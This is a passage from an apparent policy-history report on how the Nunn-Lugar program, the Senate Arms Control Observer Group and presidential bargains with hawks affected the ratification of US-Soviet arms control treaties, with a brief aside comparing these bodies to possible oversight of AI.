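
The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation had funded the task force that produced *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, also arranged the meeting at which Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar. Both foundations had already paid for research on arms control for more than a decade, and Carnegie had started a program on avoiding nuclear war in 1983.

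Gloria Duffy, who later negotiated agreements for the Nunn-Lugar program, traces the idea to a group of Harvard and Stanford scholars working in 1990 and 1991. In an anniversary column for the Commonwealth Club, a California public affairs forum, she names Carter and Stanford's William Perry as the leaders. She also credits Hamburg, his colleague Jane Wales and two Senate aides, Ken Myers and Richard Combs.

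Too much changed between the failure of Nunn-Aspin and the passage of the second bill, as the table shows, to establish that the foundation-funded study made the difference. Several of the sources Soskis used nevertheless treat Nunn-Aspin, which lacked the study, as a kind of scientific control. Soskis points out that Nunn and Lugar were both considering such legislation before they saw the research. He judges that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. Even a few months' delay would have mattered, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist at the end of December. Most of Soskis's evidence, however, comes from the participants and from reports by the foundations, which had reasons to remember their own work as important.

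### "Not foreign aid"

Almost every supporter who spoke on November 25 insisted that the money was not foreign aid. Nunn called it "self-defense." Byrd said he had voted against most foreign aid for years, would probably do so again, and did not want his constituents in West Virginia to misunderstand this vote. He also said the debate had persuaded him as he listened from the chair that morning.

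Supporters mainly argued that Soviet weapons were becoming dangerous in a new way. Nunn asked his colleagues to imagine Yugoslavia, then at war with itself, with thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Senators put the Soviet arsenal at 27,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons, and Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said at least 12,000 of the warheads could reach the United States. Moscow wanted help destroying about 15,000 weapons. According to Biden, one of Gorbachev's aides had told American officials that the Soviet military would need 40 years to dismantle the arsenal with its existing facilities.

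Supporters also argued that the program was cheap. The $500 million came to about one-sixth of 1 percent of the $291 billion defense budget. Nunn compared the choice to buying an oil filter now or paying for a new engine later.

The security argument appealed to senators who disagreed about much else. Nunn pitched the amendment to supporters of missile defense as "SDI up close." The Strategic Defense Initiative was the program to shoot down missiles in flight, and the country was spending $4 billion on it that year. John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican who had consistently tried to cut that program, supported the amendment because he thought it was a cheaper and more effective way to reduce the same danger. Byrd and Paul Sarbanes of Maryland looked forward to smaller defense budgets, and Byrd wanted to spend the savings on infrastructure.

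Supporters also gave moral reasons, but emphasized them less. Dole said that the weapons and airlift amendments were right "in a moral and humanitarian sense," after arguing at greater length that they served the national interest. Dale Bumpers of Arkansas quoted an 80-year-old cattleman who thought a fat, happy Russian was less of a threat than a starving one.

The argument's success on the 25th must have depended on more than this framing, because the same argument had failed on the 13th. Nunn credited the framing when he spoke to Budjeryn, recalling that opponents had asked why Americans should pay to support an enemy, and that the answer about American security prevailed, "although not at first." One possibility is that the argument had become more believable. A senator would have had to explain to voters why officers' housing and environmental cleanup counted as self-defense, while paying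 to destroy warheads needed very little explanation.

### Six conditions and two words

The amendment barred any spending on a country until the president certified that it was "committed to" six things:

1. Investing substantially in the destruction of its own weapons.
2. Forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed.
3. Not reusing material from dismantled warheads in new ones.
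4. Helping the United States to verify the destruction.
5. Complying with all relevant arms control agreements.
6. Respecting human rights, including the rights of minorities.

Later accounts usually attribute the conditions to Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican and one of the most conservative members of the Senate, but on the floor Nunn credited him by name only with the one on verification. Helms became a sponsor, although he missed the vote. Bernstein and Wood mistakenly describe him as a committee chairman at the time. Democrats chaired the Senate's committees in 1991, and Helms didn't take over the Foreign Relations Committee until 1995. His support therefore had some value as a signal to other conservatives, but he didn't have a chairman's power to hold up the bill.

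Biden wanted no conditions. He said that if the Soviets would let Americans help destroy their nuclear weapons, the United States should do it regardless of what else the Soviets were doing. Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, wanted far more conditions.

Wallop wanted proof of compliance, and he pointed out that the administration had already found Moscow in violation of the treaties on missile defenses and biological weapons. He and Biden disagreed over the words "committed to," which let the president certify a country whose record was still bad by judging its government's intentions. Nunn called them the key words. Wallop called them "words of convenience" for a democracy that would rather not face a violation. Nunn did give Wallop one change, rewriting the second condition on the spot to rule out more clearly the replacement of destroyed weapons, but Wallop still voted no.

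### Would the aid pay for new Soviet weapons?

Wallop's main objection was that money is fungible. Moscow had already promised to destroy these weapons, so if Americans paid for the work, the Soviets could spend what they saved on the new long-range missiles that American intelligence said they were still building.

Lugar conceded that the Soviets or their successors might eventually do the work at their own expense, but said it was in America's interest to speed it up. He added that the president could hire American contractors, and that Americans at the dismantling sites could see what happened to the weapons. Nunn expected large cuts in Soviet arms production by the spring, because the republics were refusing to pay for it. He warned that if Congress waited for intelligence agencies to confirm the cuts, it might learn at the same time that nuclear scientists had gone to Libya. Biden compared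 Wallop's position to refusing to help a man unload the gun he was pointing at you because he had broken a promise about dynamite in his garage.

Hiring American contractors doesn't really answer Wallop. It keeps anyone from stealing the aid, but a government can still save its own money when someone else pays for dismantlement. The better reply is that Moscow had little intention of paying for it soon, and aid frees money only if the recipient would otherwise have spent its own on the same thing. Nunn told Budjeryn that disarmament would not have been a priority for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were struggling to feed their people. Russia did cut its arms purchases steeply in 1992. It has built new missiles since, but a government that badly wants new missiles will probably pay for them before it pays to scrap old ones.

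Wallop's objection is stronger against factory conversion and officers' housing, because Moscow had its own reasons to spend money on both. Congress had dropped aid for both to get the law passed, but the program was soon paying for them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in the 1990s that such projects did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that the program had become a Pentagon bureaucracy.

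### From a reluctant administration to a friendly one

On November 25, nobody in the Senate, including Dole, could say for certain what the administration thought of the amendment. Nunn had sent copies to the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and had found no opposition but no active support. He predicted that a resounding vote would persuade the administration to back it. After the vote, the Los Angeles Times reported that the White House supported the new version, which fits his prediction.

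The support was thin, however. Cheney had doubts about helping a recent enemy, and the law allowed but did not require the administration to spend the money. The Pentagon also had to take the money from its existing accounts, and could not touch anything Cheney considered essential to military readiness. Nunn told Budjeryn that Bush's officials eventually understood the program's importance, but it gained momentum only after Bill Clinton became president in 1993.

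Clinton's first defense secretary was Aspin, who had sponsored the failed package. Perry succeeded him in 1994 and took a personal interest in the program, which Carter ran as an assistant secretary. Carter's deputy, Duffy, negotiated the agreements with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Wales, who had funded Carter's research while at Carnegie, joined the National Security Council staff and helped to coordinate the work. The people who had thought of the program were now in charge of it, which probably helped it more in these years than any further endorsement from a hawk could have.

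### Keeping the votes

Nunn and Lugar needed new money every year, and after the 1994 elections they had to get it from a Republican Congress. In June 1996 they and Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, proposed expanding the program. According to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996), the expansion would strengthen the existing work in the former Soviet Union, help customs officers there and in the United States catch smuggled material, and train American state and local officials to deal with a nuclear, chemical or biological attack.

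Unlike the 1991 law, the training gave senators something to show voters at home. The danger had also become easier to picture. Arlen Specter, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, recalled the poison gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which had injured more than 5,500 people. Nunn quoted a new report by a group under William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA. The group ranked the theft of nuclear weapons or material from the former Soviet Union as the most serious threat to national security. The amendment's sponsors included the conservative Republicans Phil Gramm and Orrin Hatch, and the Senate adopted it unanimously.

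John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat who supported the program, said he would vote for the amendment but thought that talk of "loose nukes" from Russia oversimplified the problem. Congress's auditors had reported for years that the United States could not reliably track the nuclear material it had exported.

The program had less support in the House than in the Senate. In 1995 the House voted to cut the program's budget by almost half, but the Senate restored much of the money. For fiscal years 2000 and 2001, Congress barred spending on a plant at Shchuchye, in Russia's Kurgan region, where the Pentagon wanted to help destroy artillery shells filled with nerve agent.

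The conditions of 1991 also caused trouble a decade later. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration declined to certify that Russia was committed to obeying the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and new projects there stopped until Congress allowed the president to waive the requirement. Congress repealed the conditions in 2007. They probably helped win conservative votes in 1991, but they also gave later skeptics a way to stop the work without voting against it.

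### What the money bought

Soskis reports that by December 2009 the program had dealt with 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines. He describes the warheads as dismantled or eliminated, but the Pentagon called them "deactivated." That term is more cautious, because workers can deactivate a warhead by taking it off its missile and storing it under guard, without destroying it.

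In a 2016 column, Duffy gives higher figures of 2,650 missiles and bombers eliminated and more than 11,000 warheads that the program eliminated or helped eliminate. She puts the total cost at more than $15 billion. Her wording is looser than the Pentagon's, so the rise from 7,514 to 11,000 warheads may partly reflect a different way of counting. Soskis reports 960 metric tons of chemical weapons destroyed by 2009, while Duffy reports 2 million artillery rounds holding 5,400 metric tons. That increase is easier to explain, because Duffy's figure matches the stockpile at Shchuchye, where Congress had once refused to pay for the plant.

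Moscow would have eliminated some of these weapons without American help, since START I required it to make deep cuts. The program's influence is clearer in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which agreed within about four years to give up the nuclear weapons on their soil. Nunn thinks the money played a huge part in their decisions, psychologically as well as economically. He is also certain that the program prevented some catastrophes, though he admits nobody will ever know how many.

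### After Russia

In June 1992, Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the agreement that covered the work in Russia. Moscow announced in October 2012 that it would not renew it. Lugar had lost his party's primary that spring, so the program was about to lose both its main foreign partner and its last founder in the Senate. The National Defense University's *20th Anniversary of the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012) describes a symposium that December where officials, members of Congress and experts celebrated the program. Barack Obama spoke there. The agreement expired the following June. A narrower one allowed some work on nuclear materials to continue, but Russia ended most of that at the end of 2014.

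Nunn partly blames the United States. He told Budjeryn that it had to be the dominant partner at first but kept that role too long, while Russia tired of being the supplicant and wanted more respect. In 1991 the sponsors had won votes by promising American control, with conditions, inspections and a preference for American technicians. The terms that reassured senators may have made the program harder for Moscow to accept once it no longer needed the money.

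By then the program had expanded well beyond the former Soviet Union, and Carter said in 2016 that it had come to address terrorism as well as the weapons of collapsing states. It now helps partner governments secure dangerous pathogens, chemicals and nuclear material. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*, part of Donald Trump's budget request, still lists Cooperative Threat Reduction separately from humanitarian assistance.

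## What did the Senate Arms Control Observer Group achieve?

Nunn and Lugar had worked together before they wrote their 1991 bill. In 1985 they became two of the four co-chairs of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group, a bipartisan group of senators who followed arms talks with the Soviet Union. Ted Stevens, who found the Soviet scientists compelling in 1991, was another co-chair. Supporters of arms control have often called for the group's revival. The Senate later approved the next two major nuclear treaties by 93–5 and 93–6, but it is hard to show that the group won any of those votes.

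### Three presidents and three unratified treaties

Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, and Robert Byrd, the Democratic minority leader, proposed the group on January 3, 1985, the first day of a new Congress. Secretary of State George Shultz was about to meet the Soviet foreign minister in Geneva to arrange new arms talks. The resolution, printed in *Dole and Byrd Introduce Arms Control Resolution* (1985) from Dole's office, praised President Reagan for making arms control a priority and urged him to be flexible. It also recommended that he add senators from both parties to the American delegation as official observers. The Senate passed it unanimously.

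The senators were trying to avoid a repeat of the 1970s, when Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, Gerald Ford signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty and Carter signed SALT II. The Senate had still not approved any of the three by 1985.

Dole and Byrd thought part of the trouble was that most senators learned about a treaty too late. Nickolas Roth gives the fullest account of their reasoning in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* (2014). Byrd complained that the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on each treaty while the rest of the Senate started studying it only after negotiations ended. By then, a senator with an objection could only vote no or demand changes that might reopen negotiations. Nunn said he wanted the Senate to give advice as well as consent, as the Constitution provides.

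### Twelve senators on the delegation

The group had ten appointed members, and Dole and Byrd belonged to it as party leaders. That made six senators from each party, although Republicans controlled the Senate. The first list, in Senator Bob Dole's office's *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), had Stevens as chairman and Nunn as his only co-chairman. By March, when the talks opened, there were four co-chairs and one new member, as Senator Bob Dole's office's *Senate Arms Control Observers Hail Start of New Talks* (1985) shows:

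| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs | Ted Stevens, Richard Lugar | Sam Nunn, Claiborne Pell |
| Members | Malcolm Wallop, John Warner, Don Nickles | Edward Kennedy, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, Al Gore |
| Party leaders | Bob Dole | Robert Byrd |

Warner had replaced Barry Goldwater, who voted against President Kennedy's test ban in 1963. Wallop, who later fought the Nunn-Lugar bill, distrusted Soviet promises as much as anyone in the Senate. Edward Kennedy, at the other end of the group's range of views, had sponsored a 1982 resolution for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

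The members took turns observing the talks but did not negotiate. They could question the American negotiators in confidence, give them advice, and meet the Soviet delegates informally. Back in Washington, they held closed briefings for senators and staff, and some aides could read the classified papers. The members were supposed to report to the Senate on the talks' progress. If the talks failed, they expected to help colleagues explain why to the public.

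Hawks and doves in the group agreed on its first joint statement, issued in Geneva in March 1985. It welcomed the talks but complained about Soviet violations of earlier agreements. The senators wrote that Moscow would have to be "far more forthcoming" about those violations if it wanted a treaty that the Senate would approve. This helped the negotiators, who could point to the people whose votes they would need. Shultz had already welcomed the group, saying he thought it would help build unity.

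### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, the first treaty from the new talks, in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. According to Time magazine, it required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,752 missiles and the United States to destroy 867.

When hearings began early in 1988, no more than a dozen senators opposed the treaty. The administration worried more about "killer" amendments, which need only a simple majority and could have forced it to renegotiate the treaty. Jesse Helms, the treaty's chief opponent, argued that it left the warheads intact and so wouldn't make anyone safer. Officials replied that the United States had insisted on keeping the warheads, partly to save scarce nuclear material and to keep Soviet inspectors away from sensitive technology.

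Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican, wanted the two sides to equalize their conventional forces in Europe first. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, weakened that argument by testifying that the treaty was "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable" and did not affect NATO's basic strategy. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 17–2, with Helms and Pressler opposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*. Pressler eventually voted for it, though we can't tell whether Crowe influenced him.

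The longest fight was about the Senate's own powers. Reagan's officials had claimed that the secret negotiating record of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let them reinterpret it to allow tests of space weapons. Democrats insisted on the stricter meaning that senators had understood when they approved the treaty. To prevent a repeat, Nunn, who by then chaired the Armed Services Committee, invited Moscow to object to anything the administration told senators about the INF Treaty that it disagreed with. He said the Senate could treat Moscow's silence as agreement.

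Byrd then proposed an amendment to the resolution of ratification saying that a president could not change the treaty's agreed interpretation without the Senate's approval. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty* reported that he considered this more important than the treaty itself. Twenty Republicans joined the Democrats in passing the amendment, and Reagan complained that parts of the resolution might be unconstitutional.

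Nunn also found faulty wording in the text, including a double negative, that he said would let the Soviets keep producing a key part of the SS-20, their main missile of this type. American negotiators had to return to Geneva and settle the point with an irritated Soviet team. An American who worked on the treaty recalled this with some bitterness in The Foreign Service Journal (2012). In his view, Democrats wanted the treaty but did not want Republicans to get all the credit in an election year, so they declared it flawed and then helped to fix it. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the Senate's five-month review had found flaws the administration had missed.

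Either way, it was odd that one of the Observer Group's co-chairs was raising objections after the signing, since the group had been created so that senators could raise them earlier. His years of following the talks may have helped him spot the problem but had not prevented it.

A summit in Moscow at the end of May 1988 gave senators a deadline, and they approved the treaty just in time. Wallop had proposed an amendment to ban any missile stage that looked like, or could replace, a stage of a banned missile (Voteview 1988). It failed, as did the other attempts to change the text, and Wallop voted against the treaty.

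### Did the observers win the votes?

Contrary to Roth's claim, not every original member voted for both the INF Treaty and START I. Wallop voted against both, and the U.S. Senate roll call for START I lists Gore as absent. The day before the START I vote, the Senate rejected an amendment by Wallop.

The group's original members were slightly less likely than other senators to support the treaties. Counting Dole and Byrd, they voted 11–1 for the INF Treaty (92 percent in favor), while other senators voted 82–4 (95 percent). On START I, they voted 10–1 (91 percent) and other senators 83–5 (94 percent). The group was so small that Wallop's votes alone account for the difference, so these figures don't show that membership made senators less likely to support the treaties. But they also give no sign that it made them more likely to.

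The group might still have worked by reassuring senators outside it, which was closer to its purpose and is what the endorser does in the model described by Kreps and colleagues. But the INF Treaty did not need much help. As many as 90 senators had expressed firm support before the final vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*. On the treaty's first full day on the floor, the Senate rejected a motion by Helms 91–6, as the Los Angeles Times' *Helms' Bid to Nullify INF Pact Is Blocked* (1988) reported.

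The same model suggests a reason. The Observer Group was most active under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, who signed START I. Neither was a dove, so they had the least need of endorsers. Roth says the group's influence is hard to demonstrate, because both parties already thought arms control was vital in those years.

Better evidence would look something like this:

- A senator who was on record as doubtful changed his mind after a briefing from the group.
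- American negotiators changed a position because the observers warned them that it would lose votes.
- Senators outside the group said at the time that they were relying on a particular observer's judgment.
- Members changed their views more than senators with similar records who had not joined.

Roth doesn't describe a case of any of these. Neither does the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group that wants the Observer Group back. Its *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) argues that the organizers made senators feel part of the process and let support grow slowly. That is plausible, and this approach may have prevented disputes that nobody recorded. The group may also have helped Nunn and Lugar to trust each other, which would have mattered a lot in November 1991. But Wallop attended the same briefings and led the opposition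 to their bill.

### From observers to a working group

In March 1999 the Senate replaced the Observer Group with the National Security Working Group. The new group had 20 seats and covered missile defenses and export controls as well as talks on weapons of mass destruction. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, said in a press release that the new group would improve oversight (U.S. Senate, 1999). The group could also meet members of foreign parliaments, such as the Russian Duma and the Israeli Knesset.

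Roth thinks Lott really wanted to reduce the Senate's attention to arms control and its expertise in the subject. He connects the change to the Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but that vote came in October 1999, more than six months later. Still, the list of members partly supports his suspicion. Lugar, Stevens and Warner remained, but the Republicans now also included Helms, who had opposed the INF Treaty and START I, and James Inhofe, who had opposed START II. Jon Kyl of Arizona became a co-chairman.

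The group did relatively little for most of George W. Bush's presidency, when there were few formal treaties to observe.

### Kyl and New START

Obama's negotiators began talks on New START in 2009, and the group started meeting again. Officials briefed it from the beginning of the negotiations until Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed the treaty in April 2010. About half of the senators invited to each meeting came, a respectable turnout given their schedules, but only two senators traveled to observe the talks. By contrast, in March 1985 all but two of the original members had been expected in Geneva for the opening of that year's talks.

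Kyl was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate and his party's main negotiator on the treaty. According to Roth, Kyl used the meetings to build a case against the treaty. An unnamed congressional aide told Roth that Kyl came looking for weaknesses to attack in front of his colleagues, and that "there wasn't a getting to yes option." After a visit to the talks in November 2009, Kyl addressed his report to the group's Republican members, whereas the Observer Group's job had been to report to the whole Senate.

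Roth says Kyl also raised missile defense and the condition of American warheads to slow things down. He thinks Kyl's larger aim was to keep Obama from bringing back the test ban treaty. The administration responded by offering Kyl more money for modernization, which was another side payment.

Senate staff tried to limit the damage by opening the meetings to everyone on the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. Democrats also made sure that either John Kerry or Carl Levin was chairing, ready to answer any question Kyl asked.

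Levin remembered the meetings more fondly. In the Congressional Record's *Authorizing Expenditures by Committees* (2013), he told the Senate that members had asked many questions, received answers, and given the administration advice, which let officials deal with concerns before they became problems in the ratification debate. Levin was defending the group's budget, so he had a reason to be generous. Roth's more critical account rests partly on one anonymous aide and does not include Kyl's side. A senator who thinks a treaty is bad is entitled to look for its weak points. Nunn had done much the same with the double negative, but he voted yes once the negotiators had fixed it.

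Only four of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START belonged to the Working Group: Lugar, Bob Corker, George Voinovich and Thad Cochran. Roth treats this as a poor result, but he does not say how many Republican members the group had. If there were nine or ten, as in 2025 and 1999, then at least 40 percent of the group's Republicans voted yes, compared with a third of all Republicans who voted. These numbers are too small to prove that the group helped, but they don't show that it failed to persuade its own members.

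### The same meetings with different aims

In 2009, as in 1985, senators from both parties could hear from the negotiators in private, ask questions and give advice before anything was final. But the leading Republicans wanted something different from the meetings. Roth says the early members believed that arms control could serve American interests and wanted the group to succeed. Wallop was an exception, but he was nearly alone in his party, whereas Kyl spoke for most Republicans in 2009.

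It would be too simple to blame Kyl for everything that went wrong. A Democrat was now president, the parties were further apart, and the Cold War was over. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also points out that nobody was in a hurry in 1985, while New START went from first talks to a Senate vote in less than two years. A longer comparison suggests that the group's condition had little to do with the size of the vote:

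| Treaty | Signed by | Condition of the group | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon (R) | Did not exist | 88–2, 1972 |
| INF Treaty | Reagan (R) | Active | 93–5, 1988 |
| START I | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Active | 93–6, 1992 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (D) | Newly renamed | 48–51, 1999 |
| Moscow Treaty | G. W. Bush (R) | Mostly dormant | 95–0, 2003 |
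| New START | Obama (D) | Revived | 71–26, 2010 |

The Senate easily approved treaties signed by Republican presidents before the group existed, while it was active, and while it was dormant. We can't tell from the table whether New START would have won fewer votes without the briefings.

Kyl may have helped the treaty by accident. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that his work in the group earned him respect among other Republicans for taking nuclear policy seriously. When the treaty's supporters bargained with him, those Republicans could see that the administration was willing to maintain the remaining weapons.

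The Center advises choosing the "right" senators for a new Observer Group, people who take the process seriously but aren't rubber stamps. This is hard to do, and would be just as hard for a similar body on AI. Each party's leader picks that party's members, so a leader who opposes an agreement can pick other opponents. If every member is known to like agreements, doubtful senators learn very little from the group's approval. Its endorsement is most valuable when some members might really oppose an agreement, but such members will sometimes do so.

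### Still there

In March 2013, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, tried to eliminate the Working Group's staff funding. The group was spending about $700,000 a year, and he said there were no public records of who worked for it or of any meeting in the previous three years. He thought the Foreign Relations Committee could do its work. Levin spoke before Paul and defended the group as perhaps unique in the Senate, because the parties had equal numbers and the majority could not control it.

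The Senate rejected Paul's amendment 53–44, with Republicans backing it 32–13 and Democrats opposing it 38–12, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 29*. By then much of the expertise was gone, because Kerry, Kyl and Lugar had all just left the Senate. Lugar had been the last of the original observers still serving, according to *Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Security* from CISSM, a University of Maryland research center. Marco Rubio became a co-chair that year alongside Dianne Feinstein, and Roth accuses him of obstructing Obama's arms control work much as Kyl had.

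The Senate has since neither abolished the group nor restored the original one. In March 2025 it appointed nine Republicans to the current group, with Deb Fischer of Nebraska as administrative co-chair (Congressional Record, 2025). Nine Democrats followed in April, led by Jack Reed of Rhode Island (Congressional Record, *Appointments*, 2025). Three of the eighteen had voted for Paul's cut in 2013: the Republicans Fischer and James Risch, and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen.

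We can't tell from appointments how often the group meets or what it does. *Sen. Schiff Appointed to U.S. Senate's National Security Working Group* (2025), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes a panel in its 40th year, but the achievement it mentions is New START, from 2010. The United States and Russia were parties to that treaty only until February 5, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

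## What did presidents give in return for hawks' support?

Private briefings required very little of a president. Kennedy, Nixon, Carter and Obama all offered hawks something more substantial, mostly military effort that the agreement did not limit. George W. Bush got the Moscow Treaty through the Senate while offering almost nothing in return. The offers are fairly easy to document, but it is harder to say how much of each the president would have done anyway, and whether it won the votes.

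### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued against a test ban for two years, most recently on July 16, 1963. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty nine days later. On August 12, a week after the signing, the Chiefs endorsed it. Walter Poole (2011), in his official history of the Joint Chiefs for 1961–1964, doubts it would be easy to find another case where the Chiefs reversed themselves so abruptly.

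Kennedy had worked on them. He discussed their opposition at a White House meeting, on a tape described in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007). On July 24 he assured the Chiefs that he would not reduce military readiness, and he asked them to weigh political considerations as well as military ones. They then questioned weapons scientists and intelligence officials, most of whom thought that the Soviets could not gain much by testing in secret. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman, drafted an endorsement that depended on four safeguards:

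1. The United States would carry out a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" program of underground tests.
2. It would maintain modern weapons laboratories.
3. It would keep its test sites ready in case it had to resume testing in the atmosphere.
4. It would get better at detecting Soviet tests.

The Chiefs now considered cheating a minor problem. They thought Moscow was more likely to renounce the treaty suddenly and start a new round of tests. They also feared that Americans would relax.

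Kennedy agreed to all the safeguards the Chiefs wanted. The Senate leaders of both parties suggested that he put his promises in writing, and his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy, 1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances." Four matched the Chiefs' safeguards. The others concerned Cuba, East Germany, nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, and the president's freedom to use nuclear weapons in a war, which Dwight Eisenhower had asked him to confirm.

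Kennedy gave up little in this bargain, because the treaty allowed underground tests and the United States was already conducting them. People who hoped the treaty would slow the development of new weapons had more reason to be disappointed. Kennedy wrote that he still hoped for a more comprehensive ban, but he had promised to test vigorously until there was one.

Poole credits the Chiefs' testimony with removing the Senate's remaining doubts. Their independence is somewhat questionable. Kennedy had chosen Taylor, whom the other Chiefs tended to see as the civilians' representative to them. Admiral George Anderson, who had quarreled with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, had left on August 1, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, the best-known hawk among them, had received only a one-year extension of his term. All the Chiefs denied being pressured. LeMay testified that the treaty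 was a net disadvantage on military and technical grounds but that political factors made up for it. Senators presumably valued his military opinion, which was more or less against the treaty.

### What Nixon wanted anyway

A few days before the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that they couldn't come home and have "the hawks as enemies." The remark appears in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, a State Department transcript. Nixon's officials had heard as early as January that no more than 20 senators would oppose an agreement, so he already had enough votes. But according to Kreps and colleagues, he wanted an overwhelming majority so that he would look like a statesman.

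After Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs made a late demand for new weapons, Nixon agreed to fund the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine, later named Trident, and to increase the defense budget in other ways. William Van Cleave, a critic of the agreements, told the Senate in July that Laird and the Chiefs considered SALT I acceptable only on those terms (testimony reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). He took this as an admission that the agreements were unsatisfactory by themselves.

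SALT I did not prevent these purchases. Article IV of the Interim Agreement, which the National Academies reprint, let both sides modernize and replace their missiles, and the agreement did not cover bombers. Kissinger later said he and Nixon had been "determined to do" these things anyway. Nixon had asked Congress for Trident money before the agreements existed.

Notes from Kissinger's office, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), describe just as openly how little the United States was giving up. The agreement on offensive weapons would interrupt Soviet programs without affecting the new American submarine or MIRVs, the multiple warheads that the United States was putting on its missiles. Congress would not have paid for the full American missile defense system "under any circumstances."

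Hawks could not demand much from Nixon when the likely alternative was George McGovern, who was about to win the Democratic nomination for president. Secretary of State William Rogers still worried that Henry Jackson would try to hold up ratification until he had seen the defense budget, according to another transcript from the Office of the Historian. But Kissinger had met Jackson that morning and thought he was "weakening." Jackson had also told him that McGovern would be a disaster for the country. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, said the Republican right would dislike the agreements but had "nowhere else to go."

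The White House wanted Jackson's help with the defense budget as well as his vote. According to a message sent during the summit, also published by the Office of the Historian, SALT I would slow the Soviets while America prepared "a major new program," provided that people like Jackson worked for the budget and stopped fighting the agreement. Nixon and Jackson both wanted the weapons, so it is a little misleading to call them a concession from one to the other.

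Jackson got two things that mattered later: White House backing for his amendment and influence over who negotiated. The Interim Agreement left the Soviets with more missiles than the United States, and his amendment called for equal limits in any future treaty. In an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, an officer recalled learning that Kissinger had let Jackson name the Joint Chiefs' representative at the next round of talks, as part of the "payment" for supporting the treaty on missile defenses. The administration also purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please hawks, though Kreps and colleagues note that this suited Nixon too.

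Nixon also did not pursue a ban on MIRVs in SALT I, partly because the Joint Chiefs would not have supported one. The United States was ahead in this technology in 1972, but the Soviets then put MIRVs on their own large and increasingly accurate missiles. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, these became a real threat to Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Moscow might have rejected a ban anyway, but hawks' terms for SALT I may have contributed to the Soviet threat that worried them during the debate on SALT II.

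### Carter looks for a hawk

Carter began his presidency by promising a step toward eliminating all nuclear weapons. He cut defense spending and canceled the B-1 bomber, which Nixon had promised the Joint Chiefs five years earlier. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance called the cancellation "politically costly," since critics took it as proof that Carter was soft on defense. The cancellation also gave hawks a reason to distrust such promises, because a later president could break them.

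SALT II, which Carter signed in June 1979, went further than SALT I. Daalder and Destler give its main limits as 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers on each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Joint Chiefs had come to support the treaty by the time the hearings began. An anonymous Pentagon official wrote that Carter had obtained their support through "a silent bargaining process" over defense programs. Winning over the Chiefs had been most of what was needed in 1972, but Carter still needed the support of a hawkish senator.

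Carter failed to win over Senator Henry Jackson and Jackson's protégé, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs on the SALT II negotiating team. Kreps and colleagues count Rowny's presence as an attempt by Carter's administration to placate Jackson, but according to the Corps of Engineers oral history, Jackson had gained the right to choose the representative in an earlier deal with Kissinger. Rowny resigned just before the signing, and Jackson opposed the treaty.

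Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter with the treaty that returned the Panama Canal, but he hoped to run against Carter for president in 1980. Two White House aides predicted in May 1979 that Baker would look for a way to support SALT II while making Carter pay "a huge and well-publicized price." He came out against it on June 27. It is not obvious what Carter could have offered a rival to win his support.

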